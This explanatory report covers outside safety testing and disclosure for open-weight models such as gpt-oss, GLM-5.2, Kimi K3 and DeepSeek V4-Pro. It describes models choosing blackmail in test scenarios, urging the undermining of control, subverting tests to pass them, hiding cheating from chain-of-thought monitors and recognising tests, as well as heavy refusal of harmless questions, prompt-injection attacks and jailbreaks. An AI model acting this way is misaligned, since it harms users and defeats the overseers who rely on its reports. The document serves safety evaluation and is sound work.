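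Researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to continue training gpt-oss-120b. They trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared both with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

On one biology test, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored higher than the human experts, who got roughly 20%. A report that gave only the first result would have been accurate about the model OpenAI published, but it would not have helped readers estimate what a determined attacker could do with it.

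The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with a browser. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

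Training on hacking puzzles made little difference. It raised the score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. On simulated computer networks, no version of gpt-oss succeeded without hints, and neither did o3. gpt-oss mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security knowledge, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity.

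Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models. They didn't retrain those models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That makes their conclusion more convincing, because the same retraining and tools would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead.

Their results are weaker evidence of how dangerous gpt-oss could become in absolute terms. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try adding the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, so a better-prepared attacker might make the model more dangerous than they did.

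Judging each new model against the best existing open model can also let risk accumulate. Each release looks acceptable if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, but after enough of them anyone could download a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk too.

Outsiders can't check the scores directly, because OpenAI published only a general description of the training and kept the modified weights private. That seems sensible, since full instructions would help attackers. Other researchers can run a similar test on the released weights, but few have a million dollars to spend on it.

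### What testers found in GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It published results for coding, but none for hacking, resistance to hijacking, or refusals. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, tested all three for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers.

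CAISI measured hacking ability with ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The closed models ran without their usual outer safeguards, such as filters, so that refusals wouldn't hide their abilities.

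CAISI then tested whether an outsider could take control of the model by planting instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it was working with. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI's automated search for new attacks needed more attempts than with other open-weight models, though fewer than with the American closed models. Z.ai could have advertised this result, so a missing safety test doesn't always mean the developer has something to hide.

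GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it had to build attacks with no stated malicious purpose. Its safeguards seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what the work involves. If Z.ai had published only the refusal rate for openly malicious requests, readers would have thought the safeguards were much stronger than they are.

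CAISI's results show how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone. The risk is higher for copies modified to remove the model's refusals, which CAISI didn't test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar hacking ability. The two institutes used largely different tests, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence of how capable GLM-5.2 is at hacking.

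AISI found that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months. It treats this gap as time to prepare, since defenders can use the best closed models before attackers can download something equally capable. If a model's report left out hacking ability, defenders could not use it to judge how much time they had.

### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were out

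Moonshot AI made Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, available through its own service on 16 July 2026. In the launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the weights by 27 July and to publish a technical report with more on the architecture, training and evaluations. It said the delay was to work out technical details with hosting companies and software maintainers.

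The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, used this period to test K3 together. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the deadline for the weights. Their main test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5.

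K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the strongest closed models. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the test gives only a rough idea of how reliable K3 is. But an attacker may need only one success, and an attacker with a true success rate of 10% would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks would be harder, especially repeated ones.

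K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target machine. The strongest models reached that level on about 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes list GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same test, although CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier. The difference suggests that changes in set-up can shift a score on this test by two or three points.

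The institutes ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability uses only ExploitBench, while their estimates for other models use several kinds of task. AISI planned to test K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 once the weights were released. The UK AISI and CAISI page, last updated on 12 August, still gives only results from the hosted model.

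Even a limited test before release has an advantage over a thorough test afterward, because the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. Moonshot did publish K3's weights, which isn't surprising given that K3's results were far below those of the best closed models. Testing before release would matter more for a model whose results were well above those of every other open model.

### The same model with and without its developer's filter

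Independent researchers have tested Moonshot's models too. Yong, Mahajan and colleagues published a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 in 2026, and Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared K3 on Moonshot's service with the released weights, run by the hosting company Together:

| Test | Moonshot's service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action in a blackmail scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
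| Honesty under pressure (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts at persuasion in the category "undermining control" | 7% | 95% |
| Refusal of harmless questions | 70% | 4% |

The differences are very large, but Agarwal changed two things at once. On Moonshot's service, K3 reasoned before answering and a filter checked the traffic, while the released weights ran with reasoning turned off and no filter. It is therefore unclear how much of the higher blackmail rate comes from removing the filter and how much from turning off reasoning. Running the weights with reasoning turned on would have helped to separate the two effects.

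The evidence is weak in other ways. Agarwal worked alone and used single prompts without tools. He describes all the audit's logs as public, but K3's answers to individual questions in two knowledge tests are missing. The audit also found, surprisingly, that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, took the harmful action in 98% of the blackmail runs, while GPT-4o did so in 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Someone should repeat the tests before anyone relies on the results, which is possible because the weights of both K3 and V4-Pro are available.

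Most of the caution on Moonshot's hosted service came from its filter, which people who download K3 don't get. The service returned empty answers to 93% of the questions in a biology knowledge test. On the released weights, K3 answered 89% of them correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o. It rarely refused harmless questions and refused 86.5% of unsafe ones. A tester with only hosted access might have concluded from the empty answers that K3 was very cautious or knew little biology.

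A provider can also cut off hosted access at any time. Agarwal used OpenAI models to answer and grade biology questions, and OpenAI revoked the account's key for prohibited biological use. The tests had already run, so the results weren't affected. But a safety tester's requests can look much like an attacker's, and a tester without a special arrangement may lose access before finishing.

### The disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro

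Outside tests can also contradict a developer's report. DeepSeek's report on V4 presented the larger model, V4-Pro, as competitive with the leading American ones, and its figures showed it to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran the weights on its own tests and found the model closer in capability to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

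CAISI gave this selection of scores, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (translating programs, private) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
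| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts ability to a scale on which every 200 extra points multiply the odds of success by about three. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

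CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap depends on which tests it chose and how it weighted them. It gave five subjects equal weight, but for V4-Pro it measured two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, with one test each. V4-Pro's scores on these two tests were among its lowest, and CAISI estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks. Giving more weight to science and mathematics would shrink the gap.

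However, CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which scores to put in its own report. It is also harder to tune a model to private tests, deliberately or by accident. By running V4-Pro on its own servers, CAISI kept the PortBench questions from DeepSeek, which would have been difficult with hosted access.

The table is only weak evidence that DeepSeek trained on the public test questions. V4-Pro scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 32 points lower. PortBench may simply be harder, and so better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

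For safety, separate figures for dangerous abilities are more useful than an overall figure like eight months. AISI found V4-Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, where it matched Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking even when it came out. Defenders therefore have less time to prepare for models that help with individual hacking tasks than for models that fully automate attacks.

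### Why outside tests can underestimate a model

Testers call it under-elicitation when their set-up fails to bring out everything a model can do. They may have given the model prompts in the wrong format, too little time to reason, or unfamiliar tools. The reasoning setting alone can change a result by about 40 percentage points, as gpt-oss's scores on AIME showed.

CAISI found a smaller example with GLM-5.2. Z.ai recommends a prompt that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. Without this prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests, so a tester who hadn't seen the recommendation would have underestimated the model's mathematical ability. Z.ai published the prompt on the model's download page, which shows that a few lines of instructions can sometimes give testers what they need without a long technical report.

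Developers can help most by publishing the intended settings and some scores that testers can try to reproduce. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, apparently the same one Z.ai serves to its users. To check that it had set the model up correctly, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results. It made a similar check on V4-Pro with GPQA-Diamond.

This check works well for short questions but less well for long tasks. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so a matching score doesn't show that the model can make good use of a tester's tools over hundreds of steps. CAISI acknowledges its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and limits on the amount of text. In hacking tests, too, a model may stall because it lacks the skill or because it handles the tools badly, and AISI says it can't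 tell which from the model's progress through a simulated attack.

The token limit can also make cheap models look less dangerous than they are. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Comparing single attempts understates what V4-Pro offers someone on a fixed budget, unless it always gets stuck at the same step and more attempts wouldn't help.

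AISI says its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Underestimates matter more in safety testing than in ranking models, because a developer has little reason to correct a score that makes its model look less useful to criminals, whereas it can dispute a low mathematics score and publish a better one.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Agarwal reports that K3's output identified the scenario as a test in 91% of the blackmail runs on the released weights, and in some other runs named the test or Anthropic, whose researchers designed it. K3 still chose blackmail in about a quarter of the runs, so recognising the test didn't reliably make it behave well. But a good score is less reassuring if the model recognised the test.

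### What the weights add, and what can't be undone

With the weights, researchers can examine the calculations inside a model as well as its answers. They could look for the internal signals that appear when K3 recognises a test, suppress them, and see whether the model then behaves worse. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. AISI says some of its safety research needs access to weights.

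Researchers can also modify an open-weight model and test the result, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. They can do this with a closed model only if its developer gives them access. CAISI could test American closed models with their outer safeguards turned off, but an independent researcher with an ordinary account could not.

People who want to misuse the model have the same freedom, and the developer can't take it back. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm. After outsiders noticed, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in a downloaded model, the developer can warn people and publish a safer version, but the old copies will keep working.

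Developers can try to reduce a model's dangerous abilities before they publish its weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reported that Moonshot had done this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also planned to publish the weights. Outsiders could then measure how well the model hacks and how much of the lost ability returns with further training.

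## Which safety questions need the training record?

Testers who download Kimi K3.1 Pro can measure how well it hacks, but they need to know something about its training to learn how well it would have hacked if Moonshot had left the cyberattack material in the training data. They also need the training record to judge whether a model's written reasoning is good evidence of its intentions, and whether a high test score reflects ability or earlier exposure to the questions. A few more figures in a technical report would help with all three questions, but outsiders can check most of those figures only if they also have data, code or logs.

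### Did removing dangerous material work?

Once a model's weights are public, a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to undo the safeguards that a lab added in post-training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried removing biology related to biological weapons from the pretraining text, so that an attacker would have to teach the model the subject from the beginning. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full text and others on a filtered version. They then measured the models' knowledge of the subject with questions whose answers are harmless but correlate with dangerous knowledge.

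Their filter had two stages. First, a language model compiled a list of telling terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and a program searched the training text for them. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then estimated whether each remaining document was actually about the subject. Because it processed so few documents, the classifier used only 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour.

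In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless, and 9.36% of the documents for a shorter final stage. In a milder version, they used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 4.96% there. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the biology questions, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

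O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best post-training methods. Even harmless training on encyclopedia text quickly undid the post-training protection, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of that science.

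The attack took only 34 GPU-hours, so anyone able to run it could easily run a longer one. The researchers argue that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the documents and questions they used cost over $200,000 to create. This is also a good reason to withhold the collection of removed documents, which could save an attacker much of the work of obtaining such text. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but not that collection.

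However, the filtered models could still use the answer when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract that contained it, so an agent with a search engine could make up for some of what it never learned. Adding a post-training method that disrupts how the model processes the subject helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied documents together. The models were small and had no chat training, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

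Casper and colleagues contrast this success with gpt-oss, for which the worst-case study found a similar kind of filter ineffective. Several explanations are plausible. OpenAI's filter may have removed too little, or gpt-oss, a much larger model, may have inferred the missing material from what remained. The testers also gave gpt-oss a web browser for its biology tasks, and filtering offers little protection against a model that can look things up. A lab planning its own filter would want to know which explanation is right, because a stricter filter would help if OpenAI's removed too little, but not if the browser supplied the missing information.

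OpenAI's documents don't give enough detail about its data filtering to assess it. Casper and colleagues say that model cards often leave out how much data the lab filtered and how much computing power it used to do so, which makes precise comparisons difficult. O'Brien and colleagues looked at other major developers that mention filtering and found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how, how much, or how it judged the result.

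For a useful comparison, a lab would have to disclose:

- the subjects it tried to remove, and at which stages of training
- the share of documents it removed, and the filter's error rates on a sample checked by people
- the scores of two models that differ only in the filter, before and after an attempt to retrain them

The last item is the most informative but also the most expensive, because it requires a second training run. A lab could use a small model for this, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and disclose that in its report.

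Filtering training data seems to work for broad areas of scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a fairly small set of documents. It works less well for general tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question, because defenders who find and repair flaws in a program need much of the same knowledge as attackers who exploit them.

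The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing cyberattack material lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, which scored 33%.

To judge the method, readers would need to know how much text Moonshot removed, at which stage, and whether the version that scored 90.5% was otherwise identical. If Moonshot removed material only after pretraining, the knowledge may still be in the model, and brief further training could bring it back. But even if outsiders saw the score recover quickly, they couldn't tell whether Moonshot had filtered too late or whether ordinary programming text had taught the model most of what it needed.

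### Can the written reasoning be trusted?

People or other models can monitor a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, for signs of misbehavior. In March 2025, OpenAI described a monitor that watched a model work on programming tasks. The model had to make automatic tests pass, and sometimes it subverted the tests instead of completing the program. The monitor could read both the model's reasoning and its actions, and it was very successful at catching this.

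If a lab penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing the tests earns 1 point and admitting to a cheat loses half a point. Cheating then earns 0.5 if the model admits it and 1 if it doesn't, while an honest attempt that succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.3 on average. Training reinforces whatever earns the most, which here is silent cheating. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn of this effect, in which a model learns to hide bad intentions while its behaviour stays the same.

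Training can also affect the reasoning when no grader reads it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so rewarding answers that look good may also make the reasoning look better than it is. And if a lab uses a monitor to find cheating and then fixes the tasks that allowed it, the cheating that survives several training runs will tend to be the kinds the monitor misses. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tests the first possibility. In one experiment, the researchers penalised a model for using the word "detector" in its answer and checked whether it also used the word less in its reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that researchers have observed this kind of spillover.

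To judge a model's reasoning, outsiders would want to know whether any reward depended on it, in how many training episodes, and what criteria the graders used. They would also want to know where the example answers came from, because a model trained on an earlier model's reasoning may pick up that model's habits.

Some labs have disclosed part of the training record. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a reward for keeping to one language and a harmlessness reward that covered the reasoning as well as the final answer. R1's reasoning may therefore contain fewer harmful statements partly because training penalised them. R1-Zero was trained with neither reward, so it should be better for studying what a model writes without them.

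Anthropic and OpenAI try to avoid grading their models' reasoning, but both have admitted to doing it by accident. In its *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error occurred only in office tasks, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it didn't know how much the error had changed the model's reasoning, but that it had plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

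Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error of this kind. It affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, but it occurred near the end of training, where it may have had more influence. A later Anthropic report estimated that at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were affected, according to a summary on the investment site Webull. OpenAI found similar errors in its own training after building a system to scan past runs for them. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored about 1.5% of the model's attempts.

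Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, suggests a simple precaution. If someone had read 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received, they would probably have noticed the 8% error. The chance of finding at least one affected example is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share affected)^100

| Model | Share affected | Chance of finding it in 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | Over 99.9% |
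| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | At least 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | About 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (earlier error) | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |

Reading examples would therefore miss the rarest errors. To catch those, Redwood proposes an automatic test in which the lab changes only the reasoning in a stored attempt and checks whether the reward changes. Outsiders could run either check if they had the reward code and a sample of the logs.

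It is harder to find out whether the accidents did any damage. OpenAI reported that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of how well a monitor can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the measure unchanged, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

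Redwood Research concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of its extra concern. To illustrate the rest, it imagined that the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts and that the grader marked down only those. The model might then learn not to mention such goals, without any visible change in OpenAI's measures. Only about 1 in 67,000 of all training attempts would be involved. But if the whole run came to ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, those attempts would contain about 150 million tokens, which might be enough to change what the model writes.

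OpenAI knows the real amount of training but left it out of the post because it is commercially sensitive. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share why. Redwood estimates a chance of about 3% that the error taught these models to stop mentioning such things. The total amount of reinforcement learning would help competitors, but it is also the number a safety reviewer most needs here.

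Outsiders who try to measure the effects themselves often can't see the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI shows users summaries of its models' reasoning and hides the original text. With an open-weight model, anyone can read the whole text. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code and most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitoring tests, so researchers can run those tests on open-weight models. Researchers can also replace the reasoning with a paraphrase and check whether the model still gets the right answer. If it does, the exact wording probably wasn't carrying a hidden message. Anthropic got this result with Mythos Preview on mathematics problems.

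These tests can show that reasoning is incomplete, but not why. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. Researchers found this by examining the model's internal calculations. The accidental grading may have contributed, or the model may not have needed to write the thought down. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic would have to train a version without the error, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Instant.

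Factors other than grading could also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Written reasoning could therefore become less useful to monitors with each new model, even if the lab never graded it. Architecture may matter too. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Press reports suggested that the model has a "looped" design, which lets it do more thinking without writing, but according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

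Davies and Bearman compared 21 facts that labs could disclose about this kind of monitoring and scored each from 1 to 5 on several criteria. Training pressure on the reasoning got 5 for how informative it is but 1 for whether outsiders could verify it. They therefore left it out of their five recommended disclosures, which mostly concern test results and access to the reasoning. They also checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published, and none fully covered all five.

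Their choice is reasonable for companies that guard their training methods, but the score of 1 reflects what those companies are willing to release. A fully open project can do better. Ai2 released the reinforcement-learning code for Olmo 3, so anyone can see what the graders receive.

### Do test scores measure ability or exposure?

A model may do well on a test because it has learned the subject or because the questions were in its training text. Islam and Zaman gave all 41 releases a zero for describing checks for this overlap, but they gave no credit to labs that described checks for only some tests, so the zeros don't mean that no lab checks.

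A lab can disclose the overlap without releasing its data. It can publish the rule it used to find matches, the number of matching questions in each test, and separate scores for matching and non-matching questions. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test of 100 questions, 20 of which appear in its training text. If it got 19 of those 20 right, it got 51 of the other 80, or 64%. The lower figure is a better estimate of how the model would do on new questions, though an imperfect one, because widely copied questions may also be easier. To allow for that, the lab could compare the results with those of a model that hadn't seen the 20 questions.

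A model trained on the answers to a hacking or biology test will look more dangerous than it is, while one trained on a test of good behaviour may look safer because it has learned what to do in that particular situation. For example, Kimi K3 had apparently been trained on text about the blackmail scenario that Agarwal used, since some of its answers named the test.

Anthropic says it excludes public tests of this kind from training by searching for canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters that a test's creators put in its files so that developers can find and remove copies. Anthropic also says it built no close copies of its alignment tests for use in training. A canary search misses text that lacks the string, such as a blog post that describes the test in other words. A useful report would add how many documents the search removed and whether the lab also looked for descriptions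 of the tests.

Overlap between test and training data can also make the results of filtering harder to interpret. Hacking puzzles often have published solutions, and a filter for cyberattack material would probably remove many of those solutions. Part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's drop from 90.5% to 81% might therefore come from losing solutions to the test, and its ability to attack a real system might have changed less. Moonshot could investigate this by testing both versions on puzzles written after it collected the training data.

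Models can also score well without knowledge by exploiting patterns in the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gave 46% on their multiple-choice biology test, where guessing gives 25%. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. Outsiders can make this correction themselves, because it requires only the test and some models. They can also write new questions to test how a model performs now. But without the training data, they can't tell how much exposure raised the scores that the lab published.

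### Which statements can outsiders check?

A technical report is the lab's own word. Even a detailed and honest one gives readers claims about the training, and they need other material to confirm them:

| Statement in a report | What outsiders need to check it | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The filter removed 8% of documents | The original text and the filtering code | That the lab trained on the filtered version |
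| Filtering reduced dangerous knowledge | Weights of models with and without the filter | That nothing else differed |
| No reward depended on the reasoning | Reward code and a random sample of grader inputs | That the logs are complete |
| The test questions weren't in the data | All the training data | That the lab used no other data |
| The model resists retraining | The final weights | Nothing, though a stronger attack may succeed |

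If outsiders had intermediate checkpoints, they could repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training, as they can with Olmo 3. They would then have to take less on trust, and a lab that had swapped the data would run a high risk of being caught.

Statements that something never happened are the hardest to confirm. A single example disproves "no grader saw the reasoning", but no sample can fully prove it. Labs have got this wrong themselves. Anthropic's error went unnoticed through the training of several models, and OpenAI found its own only when it searched old runs. An honest report written before those discoveries could have contained a false statement. It is more useful for a lab to say how it checked, and how rare an error the check would have caught, than to say only that it doesn't grade the reasoning.

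Readers can be fairly confident that these errors occurred, because Anthropic and OpenAI had little to gain by inventing them. The claim that an error did no harm needs more support, because it serves the company's interests. Redwood Research found OpenAI's account very reasonable if readers assume the best about what it left out, and somewhat weaker if they rely only on the evidence given. If readers assume that OpenAI selected its evidence to persuade them, Redwood considered the account "absolutely not convincing". OpenAI had already added answers to Redwood's most important questions by then, so a reader that suspicious would need to see the underlying records.

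## Do rivals gain from publication, and why do labs publish anyway?

Rivals gain from publication. Moonshot built its Kimi models around two designs that DeepSeek had published, and DeepSeek later trained V4 with an optimiser that Moonshot had shown how to use at scale. Labs publish anyway because they want users, staff and engineering help from outsiders, and because some don't make their money from the model itself. It is much harder to say how far reports have helped open-weight models catch up with closed ones, because the leading closed labs can read the same reports and publish little in return.

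### Three ideas that moved between labs

When a language model writes a token, its attention layers read data they have stored for every earlier token. With long documents, this data can fill much of a chip's memory. In DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one short summary per token and rebuilds the full data from it when needed. Moonshot used MLA in Kimi K2 in July 2025, and in about a quarter of the layers of Kimi K3 a year later. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each of those K3 layers stores 576 numbers per token, while ordinary attention would store 24,576, about 43 times as many.

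DeepSeek also changed how labs divide up a mixture of experts. Its DeepSeekMoE design, also from 2024, split each expert into several smaller ones and used more of them per token. This takes about the same compute but allows many more combinations. A layer that uses 2 of 16 experts can combine them in 120 ways, while splitting each expert into four gives a layer that uses 8 of 64, with about 4.4 billion combinations. DeepSeek added shared experts that process every token, so that the others don't each have to learn the same common patterns. DeepSeek-V3 had 256 small experts per layer and K2 had 384, both with 8 active per token and one shared.

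The third idea, the Muon optimiser, went from Moonshot to DeepSeek. For each block of weights, an optimiser works out a table of proposed changes, and a few patterns usually dominate it. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues described in a 2024 blog post, evens the patterns out so that the weaker ones also get a proper step. In mathematical terms, it writes the table as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each pattern, and replaces it with UVᵀ, in which every strength is 1. An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon repeatedly replaces each strength s with

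as + bs³ + cs⁵

DeepSeek does this ten times. For the first eight rounds, it sets a, b and c to 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, which strengthen weak patterns quickly. A strength of 0.10 becomes 0.34 in one round. With these coefficients, the strengths never settle exactly at 1, so DeepSeek switches to 2, −1.5 and 0.5 for the last two rounds, which take a strength of 0.70 to 0.97 and then to 1.00.

Jordan and colleagues had tested the Muon optimiser on small models. In February 2025 Moonshot used it to train a 16-billion-parameter model. For larger runs, Moonshot added weight decay, which stops the weights from growing too large, and rescaled the updates so that labs could keep the settings they had tuned for AdamW, the usual optimiser. Moonshot reported reaching the same loss as AdamW with about half the computing power. DeepSeek credits both publications in its V4 report and uses Moonshot's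 weight decay and rescaling. It left out QK-Clip, Moonshot's remedy for attention scores that grow out of control, because V4's architecture already prevents the problem.

A rival could have copied MLA and the small experts without reading a report, because the shape of the layers comes with the weights. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), for example, takes the arrangement of K3's 93 layers from the configuration file that Moonshot released. But such files don't describe the optimiser, so DeepSeek needed Moonshot's paper to learn how to make Muon work at scale.

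These transfers were slow. Moonshot's K2 used MLA 14 months after DeepSeek-V2 did, and DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, used Muon about as long after Moonshot's paper. By the time Moonshot used MLA in K3, DeepSeek had moved on to a different scheme that merges the notes of neighbouring tokens. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the memory for notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed. A lab that publishes a component can therefore keep some of its lead if it continues to develop new ones.

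Rivals also fixed problems in each other's designs. V3 keeps its experts equally busy by lowering an overloaded expert's score by a small fixed amount after each step. If an expert should receive 1,000 tokens, to use invented numbers, V3 makes the same correction whether it received 1,001 or 3,000. Moonshot's replacement, quantile balancing, uses the scores from one batch to calculate the correction that would have sent the expert about 1,000. DeepSeek, in turn, improved hyper-connections, a ByteDance design that widens the channel between layers. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, so it limited how the channels mix to keep mixing from amplifying the signal.

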